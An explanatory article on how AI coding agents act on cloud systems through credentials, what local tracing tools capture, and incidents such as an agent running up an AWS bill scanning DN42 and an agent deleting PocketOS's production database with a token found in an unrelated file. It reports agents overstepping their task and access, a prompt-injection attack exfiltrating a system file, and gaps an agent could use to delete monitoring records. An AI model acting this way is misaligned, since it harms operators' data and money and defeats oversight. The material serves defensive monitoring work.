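# AI agents acting on remote systems through credentials: what local traces miss and how provider logs and limited credentials help

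## What happens when an agent uses a credential to act on another system?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task by choosing actions, usually commands on a computer, and reading the results. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and much of that work involves systems beyond the computer where the agent runs. With the right credential, an agent can rent a server, start a job on a cluster or delete a database with a single command. The hardware usually belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the change takes place in the provider's data centres. A recording on the agent's own computer captures the request and the response, but not what happens on the remote system.

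That gap matters to anyone who later has to work out what an agent did, such as an operator with an unexpected bill or a security team after an incident. Here, a *remote effect* is a change that an agent's request causes on a system outside the agent's own environment.

### From a model's reply to a shell command

A language model only produces text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with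 a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. An *agent run* is one execution of this loop on a task, from the first prompt to the last action.

The important tool for remote effects is the shell, the text interface that people and programs use to start other programs. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the model requests `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the harness returns the file's text under the same call number. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Bash tool*, Claude likewise only names a command. The developer's application runs it in its own shell process and returns whatever the command printed.

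In this cycle, the harness handles commands the same way whether their effects are local or remote. It passes both `cat README.md` and `aws ec2 run-instances` to the shell as strings, but the second starts a program built to send requests to AWS.

### The sandbox and the local trace

Running a model's text as commands is risky, so developers usually run the commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted machine or container. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen stresses that the limits also apply to every process a command starts. By default, Codex can read almost any file, can write only in the project folder, and has no internet access unless the user grants it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that is off by default. According to Anthropic, this sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file tools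 run outside it, as do local MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

A sandbox's network rule limits what an agent can do to remote systems. A sandbox without internet access blocks `aws ec2 run-instances`, but an agent whose task includes managing cloud servers needs the connection, and a rule that allows it is coarse. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, filters by domain, and a request to list servers goes to the same domain as a request to delete them.

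A *local trace* is the record made where the agent runs. The simplest kind is the harness's own log of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample wrapper, a few lines of Python that log each command before it runs and the first 200 characters of its output afterwards. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company keeps agent logs to audit what its own coding agents did. A fuller trace also records processes, system calls, files and network connections at the operating-system level.

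### Credentials, principals and permissions

A cloud provider has to work out who sent each request it receives. A *credential* is a secret, such as an API key or a token, that makes a service accept a request as coming from a given identity, called the *principal*. In AWS, the principal may be a *user*, which is a standing identity for one person or program, or a *role*, which has permissions but no permanent key of its own. When a person or program "assumes" a role, AWS issues temporary credentials for it. Long-term credentials have no expiry date, and AWS advises against using them with its command-line tool because a thief can use a stolen short-term credential only until it expires.

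*Policies* determine what a principal may do. They are structured text documents, and AWS lets administrators attach them either to an identity or to a resource such as a storage bucket. AWS's *How IAM works* sets out how the permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), combines them:

- IAM denies every request by default.
- An explicit "allow" in a policy overrides that default.
- An explicit "deny" in any policy overrides every "allow".
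- Where an organisation has set outer limits on an account, a role or a session, those limits must allow the request too.

A credential whose policy allows `ec2:RunInstances` but omits `ec2:TerminateInstances` lets an agent start servers but not delete them. That may be a poor fit for an agent that should delete the servers it starts.

By default, these rules apply in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the request. When a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop, the command-line tools use the developer's credentials, and AWS attributes the resulting actions to the developer. AWS warns that developers often share their own administrator access with agents. Developers get such broad access on the assumption that they will think before deleting anything, but an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

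### What a request can change

Providers split most of their services into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the interface for creating, describing, changing and deleting resources, and the data plane does the work the resources exist to do. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies launching a server as a control-plane action and the running server as part of the data plane. Creating a storage bucket is also a control-plane action, while writing a file into it is a data-plane action. A complete record of control-plane activity would therefore still omit everything a program did inside the server after launch.

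Agents cause remote effects in roughly three ways. They start machines, which can then run any software. They submit programs as jobs to a cluster or batch service, which chooses the hardware and may not run them until hours after the agent has finished. And they change hosted services, for instance by deleting a storage bucket, editing group membership or overwriting records in a managed database. Changes to hosted services often leave nothing running. They may be complete by the time the service replies, and some are permanent.

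### One command, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a program on a clean server, and the model requests this shell command:

`aws ec2 run-instances --image-id ami-173d747e --instance-type t2.micro`

`aws` is the AWS command-line interface (CLI). EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) is the service that rents out virtual servers, or "instances". The image ID selects the disk image from which the server boots, and the type sets its size. According to *run-instances*, AWS's reference page for the command, AWS picks a default network and default firewall rules if the caller specifies none. Adding the `--count` option would let the same command request many servers.

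| Step | What happens | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The CLI finds a credential | Agent's machine |
| 2 | The CLI signs the request | Agent's machine |
| 3 | The request travels over an encrypted connection | From the agent's machine to AWS |
| 4 | AWS checks the signature and the permissions | AWS |
| 5 | AWS writes a log entry | AWS |
| 6 | AWS returns an instance ID | From AWS to the agent's machine |
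| 7 | AWS prepares and boots the server | AWS |
| 8 | The server keeps running after the agent's process ends | AWS |

The command contains no key, so the CLI looks for one in a fixed order across ten places listed by AWS. It checks command-line options first, then environment variables, then role settings, login sessions and files such as `~/.aws/credentials`, and finally the credentials that AWS supplies to containers and servers it hosts. The secret therefore never has to appear in the model's context. The agent can use it if someone has logged in on that machine and the sandbox leaves the saved credentials readable. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives the general rule that code generated by an agent can use the files, credentials and network access of its environment.

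Next the CLI signs the request. It derives a signing key from the secret key, the date, the region and the service name, so the signing key works only for that combination. It uses this key to compute a signature over the details of the request, which it adds as a header. The secret key itself stays on the machine. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the two signatures differ or, in most cases, if more than five minutes have passed since the request's timestamp. Many other services use a simpler scheme in which the client sends the API key itself with each request. Either way, the provider learns that the sender could use a particular credential, but not which agent run was using it or whether an agent was involved at all.

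The signed request then leaves the machine. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2* requires encryption with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing. Someone watching the network from outside the CLI's process sees little more than encrypted data going to an AWS address.

AWS handles the request from here. IAM gathers the action, the resource, the principal, the sender's network address and the time, and checks them against the policies. If no policy allows `ec2:RunInstances`, the request fails and the agent gets an error. AWS also records the request in CloudTrail, its log of calls to its services. Sample entries from AWS identify the role, the session and the operation. The entry is stored in the customer's AWS account, so a tracer on the agent's machine doesn't capture it.

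If the policies allow the launch, AWS sends back a long block of structured text. In the sample reply in AWS's guide to version 1 of the CLI, the useful parts are an instance ID, `i-5203422c`, and a state, "pending". The CLI prints the reply, the harness passes it to the model, and the local trace keeps all or part of it. The ID in that sample comes well after the 200-character limit in Anthropic's example wrapper, so the wrapper, used as printed, would log the launch but not the ID. A longer limit fixes this, but someone has to set it before the launch.

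"Pending" means the server is not ready yet. The control plane still has to find a physical host with spare capacity, attach the network and the disk, generate credentials and apply the firewall rules. The state changes to "running" after a few minutes, but the original command has finished by then, so the agent normally has to send another request to learn of the change. Even that request may not show the change at first, because the result of one command may not be immediately visible to the next, according to AWS's *describe-instances* documentation.

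Once running, the server is a separate computer. If the launch command included a startup script (the `--user-data` option), the server begins work without anyone logging in. If the command attached a role, programs on the server receive temporary credentials for that role and can send their own requests to AWS. Programs on the server do not descend from any process in the sandbox, so the local trace has no record of them apart from what the agent later fetches or the server sends back.

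Then the agent writes its final message and its process exits. An operator can also clean up the local machine with a timeout routine like the one in Anthropic's documentation, which kills the shell and every process a command started. That routine can't stop the rented server, because it only reaches processes running under the local operating system. The server runs until a person or a program stops it. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, AWS bills for every second of running time, with a one-minute minimum, even if the server sits idle. Deleting the server from outside takes a separate `terminate-instances` request with the ID from the first reply.

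The timeout routine can make matters worse. If the time limit expires after the request reaches AWS but before the reply returns, the routine kills the CLI and the trace records that the command did not finish, but the server still boots. The agent sees only an error message, so it may well run the command again and start a second server.

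## What can tracing on the agent's own machine record, and where does it stop?

Developers can trace an agent on its own machine at three levels. The harness can log the agent's tool calls, the operating system can report which processes ran and what they touched, and probes on encryption functions can copy network traffic while it is still readable. How much of a remote request these traces capture depends on details as small as the programming language of the tool the agent used.

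### Tool-call logs

A tool-call log puts the user's prompt, the model's chosen command and the command's output in one place. Its weakness is that the harness writes it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tracer that stores agent logs and operating-system records separately, because a logged shell command does not prove that the matching process ran. The tracer labels every link it draws between the two.

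The log also doesn't record what a command did beyond what it printed. If the model requests `python deploy.py` and the script starts ten servers but prints only "done", the log contains only the command and "done". The script's code may appear in an earlier tool call if the agent wrote it during the same run, but someone would still have to infer from the code what the script probably did.

### Processes and system calls

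To open a file or contact the network, a program must make a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat2` is one of the calls that open a file, and `connect` opens a network connection. A record of these calls is evidence that does not depend on the harness.

The standard Linux tool strace records the system calls made by a process and its descendants. ExecWeave can use it as one source. The resulting records show which file a process opened and whether it asked to read or write, but not the data it read or wrote. They also omit activity outside the traced process and its descendants.

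Some tracers instead take snapshots of running processes at intervals, which works on more operating systems but can miss short-lived processes. Wong and Chen tested this with 30 trials per setting. Snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 trials. Snapshots every 500 milliseconds never caught it, and they caught a process lasting a quarter of a second in only 13 trials. The collector also made three test workloads take between 62% and 409% longer. Agents start many short-lived processes, so a gap in this kind of trace is weak evidence that nothing ran.

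### AgentSight and traffic before encryption

System calls don't show what a program sends over an encrypted connection, because the program encrypts the data before passing it to the kernel. Many programs leave the encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. A program using OpenSSL passes readable text to `SSL_write` and gets readable text back from `SSL_read`. A probe on those functions can copy the text without breaking the encryption.

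*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with system-call tracing. Its tracer uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs in the kernel when chosen events occur. Probes on `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` copy the agent's conversation with its model. Kernel probes record new processes and calls such as `execve`, `openat2` and `connect`.

Working out which system calls came from which model reply is harder. AgentSight builds a tree of every process that descends from the agent, and its kernel probes discard events from outside the tree. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply. It also compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. A second language model then reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

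Zheng and colleagues call the resulting causal links definitive, which seems too strong. Wong and Chen use a stricter rule in ExecWeave, which links a logged command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. When they removed the true process from their test data and left a single similar process, the rule could link the command to the wrong one. Matching by time and text has the same weakness whenever the real event is missing from the record.

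AgentSight slows the agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with and without the tracer, and found an average slowdown of 2.9%. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later timed AgentSight on a different machine with a newer version of Claude Code, and their three results also average 2.9%.

The evidence that AgentSight is useful comes from three case studies. In one, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a C project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read the system file `/etc/passwd` and sent its contents to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly identified the sequence as an attack. The other two cases were an agent that kept repeating a failing web search and six coding agents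 that delayed each other by locking files. None of the tests checked what a remote service did, and the record of the attack ends when the file's contents leave the machine.

### Delayed and detached processes

AgentSight's process tree and time window both fail to link an action to the agent if the agent schedules it for later. For example, an agent can add an entry to cron, the Linux service that runs commands on a schedule, and then exit. When cron runs the command an hour later, the process does not descend from the agent and falls far outside any half-second window.

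AgentLoupe addresses this with labels. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, a kernel probe assigns a number to that exchange. Child processes inherit the number. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any process that later opens or executes the file. Network sockets can also carry the number.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent wrote a script that opened a shell for an attacker and scheduled it through cron. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the later shell and its network connection to the original request. Both ends of that connection were on the same machine (a loopback connection). In the second, one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

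AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a real link. They argue convincingly from AgentSight's design that it would fail on both attacks, but they leave a direct comparison to future work.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and ordinary files and does not try to read the model's conversation. In the researchers' test, a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two storage methods on each of two machines. The researchers built the workload to produce that exact chain, so the perfect score is evidence of repeatability more than of accuracy in ordinary use. In a separate stress test, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to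 3.5%.

Agent-Warden's scope is also narrower than AgentLoupe's. It does not cover network endpoints, so its graph would omit a connection to AWS. It also misses memory-mapped files and io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs read and write without the usual system calls. The file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes earlier if memory runs short.

Both tools would help with some remote effects. Suppose an agent schedules `aws ec2 run-instances` to run every night. AgentSight would record the change to the schedule but none of the launches. AgentLoupe's rules would label each night's `aws` process with the number of the conversation that set up the schedule. But that number exists only in the local kernel's memory, and the request AWS receives doesn't include it.

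### What each level records of a server launch

If the agent runs `aws ec2 run-instances` directly, the three kinds of trace can contain the following:

| Fact | Tool-call log | System-call trace | Decrypted CLI traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command as typed | Yes | Yes, in the arguments of `execve` | No |
| Credential | No | Name of the file the CLI opened, if any | Public ID of the key |
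| Contact with AWS | No | Network address and port | Host name |
| Request as sent | No | No | Yes |
| Instance ID | If the log keeps enough output | Only if the tracer stores what the CLI prints | Yes |
| Whether the server finished booting | No | No | No |
| What the server then did | No | No | No |

The system-call trace is informative here only because the CLI takes its instructions as arguments. If the agent runs a Python script that uses boto3, AWS's library for Python, the `execve` record contains just the script's name. The rest of the trace shows a Python process connecting to an Amazon address, and that connection looks the same whether the script is listing servers or deleting them. Counting connections doesn't help much, since a script can send many requests over one connection.

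Decrypted traffic solves this problem when it is available. The request contains the operation, the disk image, the server type and the number of servers, and the reply contains the instance ID. But AgentSight and AgentLoupe aim their probes at the agent's conversation with its model. AgentLoupe keeps only the text that it classifies as prompts, responses or tool calls, so by that rule it would not record a launch request to EC2. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, offers a general-purpose eBPF tracer that can interpret the contents of requests to several AWS services, including the storage service S3 and the AI service Bedrock, but its feature list does not include EC2.

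A local trace can still capture the reply indirectly, through the agent's conversation with the model. The next prompt includes the CLI's output, so a probe on the agent's connection to the model will usually pick up the instance ID. This fails if the harness shortens the output before adding it to the prompt or if the agent's script never printed the ID.

### Which encryption libraries the probes cover

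To read the CLI's traffic directly, a tracer has to attach its probes to the copy of the encryption library that the CLI uses. Version 1 of the AWS CLI uses Python's OpenSSL, according to AWS. For version 2, the copy can depend on the build. A user pointed out in the AWS CLI's issue thread *Add CHANGELOG entry for OpenSSL 1.1.1x* that the ARM build of version 2.15.11 came with its own OpenSSL file, while the build for Intel-type processors did not. A probe on the operating system's copy of OpenSSL would record nothing from that ARM build. This is easy to fix once someone notices. eCapture, another eBPF tracer, searches the system's library folders by default but lets the user give a different path.

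Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud resources, could launch the same server, but it is written in the Go language, and Go tools need different probes. Go has its own encryption code, which the compiler builds into every program. A Go program never calls OpenSSL's `SSL_write`, so the probes in the AgentSight paper would miss its requests. Speedscale's *Under the Hood with Go TLS and eBPF* describes how to trace such programs. The tracer has to find Go's own `Read` and `Write` functions separately in each program file, because their location varies.

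The request is easier to capture than the reply because its text is ready when `Write` begins. The reply, which contains the instance ID, is only available when `Read` finishes. Tracing tools usually catch the end of a function by replacing its return address, the stored location where the program should continue. Go checks these addresses when it resizes its working memory, and Liang (2023) explains that the program crashes if the check finds an unrecognised one. Speedscale avoids this by searching the function's machine code for every return instruction and putting an ordinary probe on each.

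Even this depends on the program file containing a table of function names, which publishers often strip out to save space. Pixie's *Data sources* lists Go encryption as supported only for programs with debug information. Coroot's *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* notes that in Rust programs using the rustls library, the readable reply appears only after the system call that received it has finished, so the tracer has to store the connection and match the reply to it afterwards. Delnano's *eBPF TLS tracing* (2024) explains that tracers need this upkeep because the internals of encryption libraries, unlike system calls, are not stable.

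Tracing is harder, but still possible, when a program has no table of function names. eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes how AgentSight's probes stopped working on a newer version of Claude Code, which has its encryption library built in and its function names removed. AgentSight's developers found the functions by searching for byte patterns from a public build of Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on. The spacing between the matches was identical in both files, and the probes then worked.

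The same account shows how an empty trace can mislead. The first capture contained nothing because the probes had no function to attach to. A later one was empty because the developers had filtered for processes named "claude", while the traffic came from a thread named "HTTP Client". A third contained no conversation with the model because nobody had sent it a message during the capture, but the developers suspected a second, hidden encryption path and spent some time investigating it.

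Decrypted traces can also expose credentials. If a service, unlike AWS, expects the key or token itself with each request, a probe copies that too. The headers that eunomia captured from Claude Code included its login token. The project page for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* tells users to treat the recordings as sensitive.

### Is kernel-level observation comprehensive?

Zheng and colleagues say that AgentSight's kernel monitoring ensures "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". They also say that the boundaries it monitors are tamper-proof.

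Tracing has limits even on the agent's own machine. AgentSight deliberately discards events from outside the agent's process tree, so it misses the cron job. Its kernel probes work only on Linux. On a Mac or Windows computer, it relies on session files that the agents write, which are tool-call logs. Installing the probes requires administrator rights, and an agent with the same rights could presumably remove them. Cui and colleagues state that their design assumes the attacker does not control the kernel. By default, AgentSight saves its recordings in the folder where the user started it, which is often the folder the agent is working in. An agent that can write to that folder can normally delete the recording.

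For remote effects the claim is beside the point, because the actions happen under a different kernel. A perfect trace of the agent's machine, with every request and reply decrypted, would still leave out:

- anything that happens to the server after the reply, unless the agent asks about it again. The server may fail to boot, for instance, or another user may delete it.
- the programs that run on the new server and the requests they send. An operator could install a tracer there as well, but not on a managed database or storage service, where the provider controls the operating system.
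- the actions of a remote go-between. As Wong and Chen point out, local evidence can establish that an agent called a remote MCP server, but not what that server did next. If the MCP server holds its own AWS credential and launches the machine, the agent's computer never contacts AWS at all.
- any use of the credential from another computer.

The AgentSight paper describes an attack in which a hidden instruction led an agent to send the contents of `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. If the instruction had named `~/.aws/credentials` instead, the local trace would have looked much the same. Whoever ran the server could then have started machines in the victim's account from anywhere, for as long as the credential stayed valid. Those requests would not involve the agent's machine, so no tracer on it could record them.

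## What has gone wrong when agents were given access to cloud accounts?

In May 2026, an agent with an AWS key ran up a bill of several thousand dollars on servers its operator didn't need. Two weeks earlier, another agent had deleted a company's production database with a single request. Press reports linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to an interruption at AWS in December 2025. The people involved in the first two cases described them in enough detail to show which records held the evidence and whether reading those records sooner would have helped.

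### DN42: a day of unwanted servers

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running a network the way an internet provider does. They link their machines over private connections and use BGP, the protocol internet networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. New members register by submitting a change to a shared repository. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes an agent's attempt to join on 9 May.

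The agent posted a public request for help, saying that its user wanted it to join DN42 and "create an index of the network", but that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The user had given it an AWS API key and a deadline of the following week, when the agent said the key would expire. AWS's long-term keys have no expiry date, so the user may have planned to delete the key by hand, or the agent may have misunderstood. A one-week limit would not have prevented the costs, which built up in about a day.

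DN42's administrators told the agent to read the registration guide and get its owner's permission. It returned with a registration and a plan to scan the network hourly. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* lists the equipment: five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, plus load balancers and several functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs on demand.

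No amount of hardware could have finished the scan as the agent described it. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a programming blog's account based on Lan Tian's post, the agent proposed to scan the address block fd00::/8 at a combined 100 gigabits per second. That block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. One DN42 member estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2^64 addresses would take on the order of a thousand years at that speed. The traffic would also have overloaded the connections of members who had between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. Other members thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough, presumably for a scan limited to addresses in use.

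The agent created its servers with CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds the resources described in a template file. The operator later said that the agent had deployed the same template repeatedly, which duplicated the servers, load balancers and functions. In a tool-call log, each deployment can appear as a single short command, because the number of servers is set in the template.

The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, complaining on the registration thread of "much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations from members in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The operator later said that AWS had cut the bill to $1,894.

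The operator found out about the expense only through a card charge, although the agent had been announcing it in public. It reminded the administrators several times that its cluster was "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The people reading those messages had no control over the AWS account and, by then, little sympathy for its owner. Lan Tian recounts that members silently agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. They gave it long calculations to do, and one of them sent it to a website full of generated nonsense.

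Those messages were also incomplete, since the agent described one cluster of five servers and the operator blamed the bill on many copies of it. The CloudTrail log in the operator's AWS account should show when and how often the agent deployed the template, but outsiders can't read it. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that the original request requires a sign-in to view and that the email is missing from the public archive. The story therefore rests on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements. Both cost figures come from the operator, who gave the higher one while asking for money.

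To end the charges, the operator also had to find and delete every copy of the stack. The operator promised that the next agent would get "only a restricted aws key" and a limit on scanning speed. The restricted key seems a good idea, since a key that could not launch large servers would have prevented most of this bill even with nobody watching. The programming blog calls the operator's plan the wrong lesson and argues for closer human supervision. Kelly notes that there is no evidence the operator ever adopted the restricted key.

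### The delay in billing data

Customers learn about unexpected spending late because AWS measures usage first and calculates charges afterwards. InfoQ reports a delay of up to 24 hours in Cost Explorer, AWS's spending dashboard. AWS Budgets, which compares spending with a customer's chosen limit, uses the same delayed data. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, budget information is updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. A request to launch a server, by contrast, appears in CloudTrail within minutes.

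The DN42 bill gives a rough idea of what that difference is worth. Spread evenly over 24 hours, $6,531 is about $272 an hour.

| Signal | Delay | Approximate spending by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert on a CloudTrail entry | Say 10 minutes | $45 |
| Next update of AWS Budgets | 8 to 12 hours | $2,200 to $3,300 |
| Cost Explorer at its slowest | 24 hours | $6,500 |

Spending was surely uneven because each new copy of the stack raised the hourly cost, so the figures in the first two rows are probably too high. But the Budgets row assumes that the billing data is current at the time of the update. AWS promises to refresh that data only once a day, so the wait could be longer than the row shows.

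When spending crosses the limit, AWS Budgets can send a message and also attach a policy that stops the account from creating more resources. The policy would have prevented later copies of the DN42 stack, but only after the budget data caught up, and it would not have stopped servers that were already running.

DN42 is an example of someone learning about a cost from a card charge. InfoQ's article comes close to treating it as proof that budget alerts fail against agents, but it is unclear whether the operator had set one. The programming blog states that the operator had no billing alarm, while Kelly more carefully notes that the public record does not reveal whether one was configured. AWS's published update times are slow enough to be a reason not to rely on budget alerts, even without DN42.

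InfoQ describes another incident in which the delay mattered, though human attackers caused this one. They took permanent access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 for one day. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who publicised the case, said the keys gave full access to Bedrock and every model was enabled by default. A commenter on his post calculated that the attackers could have run up the entire charge in the hours before a budget action took effect.

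Schmidt recommends alerts on CloudTrail entries for launches of large servers, and InfoQ also recommends them for calls to AI models and the creation of CloudFormation stacks. Someone has to set up these alerts before the agent starts, because a log entry does not alert anyone by itself. A launch entry gives the type of server but not its price, so the alert rule has to list the expensive types. An alert on every model call would have been useless to the agency, because its own chatbot made such calls. The agency needed a rule that counted the calls or picked out models the chatbot never used.

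A well-chosen alert rule would probably have caught the DN42 agent at its first deployment, because an ordinary hobbyist has little reason to launch one server with 48 processors, let alone five. The alert would have saved the money only if the operator had read it, and the operator had left the agent alone for a day.

### PocketOS: one request, one database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account of the incident, the day after it happened. The dates he mentions put the incident on Friday 24 April 2026.

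The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

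The agent needed a credential to do that, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request using curl, a common program for making web requests, and Railway deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

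Crane noticed quickly and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A missing production database is much harder to overlook than a few extra servers, because the product stops working. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

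This case was close to ideal for local tracing because the agent had put the entire request on curl's command line, including `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. A tool-call log or an `execve` record would contain all of it. A network filter would have helped no more than with AWS, because Railway also accepts deletions and harmless queries at the same address. The command also contained the token, so anyone keeping these records would have to protect them.

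Even so, the command left out the most important facts. The volume's ID, which began with `3d2c42fb`, didn't indicate that the volume belonged to production, so a person reviewing the command for approval could easily have made the same mistake as the agent. The command also didn't mention backups, which Railway's system apparently deleted along with the volume.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The agent also cited an instruction never to run destructive git commands without permission. Crane counts this as a safeguard that failed, but the rule as quoted covers git, a tool for managing versions of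 code, not cloud storage. He is right more broadly that a written instruction can influence a model but cannot block a request.

#### What Railway could see

Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and believed that everything newer was gone. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the whole database. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

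The agent's machine held a precise record of the request, and Crane could see the state of his account in Railway's dashboard, but both were misleading about whether his data had survived, which mattered most to him. Only Railway's staff could check the company's disks.

Railway (2025) also introduced an audit log in December, four months before the incident. Each entry records the event, project, environment, user and time. The agent's command did not specify the environment, but a log entry for the deletion should have shown, after the fact, that the volume was in production. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes such an entry.

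Railway keeps such an entry in its audit logs for 48 hours on its free, trial and hobby plans, 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months for enterprise customers. If an agent deleted something on a hobby account on a Friday afternoon, the entry would be gone by Monday morning.

#### The argument over the token

Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for managing domains could delete a database. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and a customer could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

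Abdelwahab is right that PocketOS could have had a narrower token. But the three ordinary types he lists restrict where a token works, and Crane's complaint was partly about what a token can do there. A token limited to staging would have saved the database but could not have managed the live product's domains. A token limited to production could have managed them but, going by Abdelwahab's description, could still have deleted the production volume. Railway's fourth option, a login system for outside applications, offers finer permissions, but Railway designed it for a different purpose.

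A week after the incident, Railway made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Its dashboard had long offered the same recovery period, but deletions through the API had taken effect at once. At least one other customer had already lost a volume this way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a user asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent and that the recovery period applies only to the dashboard.

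This kind of fix protects against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents, and it works even if the token grants too much access and nobody is watching at the time. However, someone has to notice the problem within two days, which PocketOS would easily have done but the owner of a rarely used archive might not.

### Kiro and the question of blame

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service was interrupted. Press accounts linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own AI agent. Amazon replied that misconfigured access was the cause.

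These explanations are compatible. An agent can interrupt a service only if it sends a harmful request and the provider accepts it. Amazon's reply is about the second condition. If the access settings were too broad, a person using the same credential could have caused the same interruption, and correcting the settings would protect against harmful requests from people and agents alike. But the agent may still have contributed. Railway's API had accepted immediate deletions from people and scripts too, and PocketOS still lost its database because an agent chose to send one during an unrelated task.

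The provider's logs could settle only part of such a dispute. If an engineer's agent uses the engineer's own credential, the log entry may look the same whether the engineer or the agent made the decision. The agent's tool-call log would show which of them did, if someone had kept it.

Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolated containers, describes the December outage as part of a wider pattern at Amazon. It cites internal briefing notes about incidents with a "high blast radius" connected to AI-assisted changes. It also points to two failures of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, which it attributes to deployed AI-written code. Faulty code is a separate problem from an agent misusing a credential, because it can cause damage through a company's normal release process long after the agent has finished, even if the agent never had access to the live system.

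### When a faster record helps

The PocketOS agent left a nearly perfect local record of its deletion command, but Railway accepted the request because the token allowed it, and the deletion took effect before anyone could have read a log. More detailed tracing on the developer's machine would not have prevented this. To avoid lasting damage, the request had to fail at Railway or the deletion had to be reversible. If Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident is right, that failure was also mainly a permissions problem.

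The DN42 agent also had far more permission than it needed, but in this case the damage grew by the hour. If the operator had seen the first deployment within ten minutes, they could have deleted the servers and paid perhaps a hundredth of the final bill. The deployment was visible all day in the AWS account and in the agent's own public messages, but the operator was relying on a credit card statement.

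## What does a provider's audit log record, and what does it leave out?

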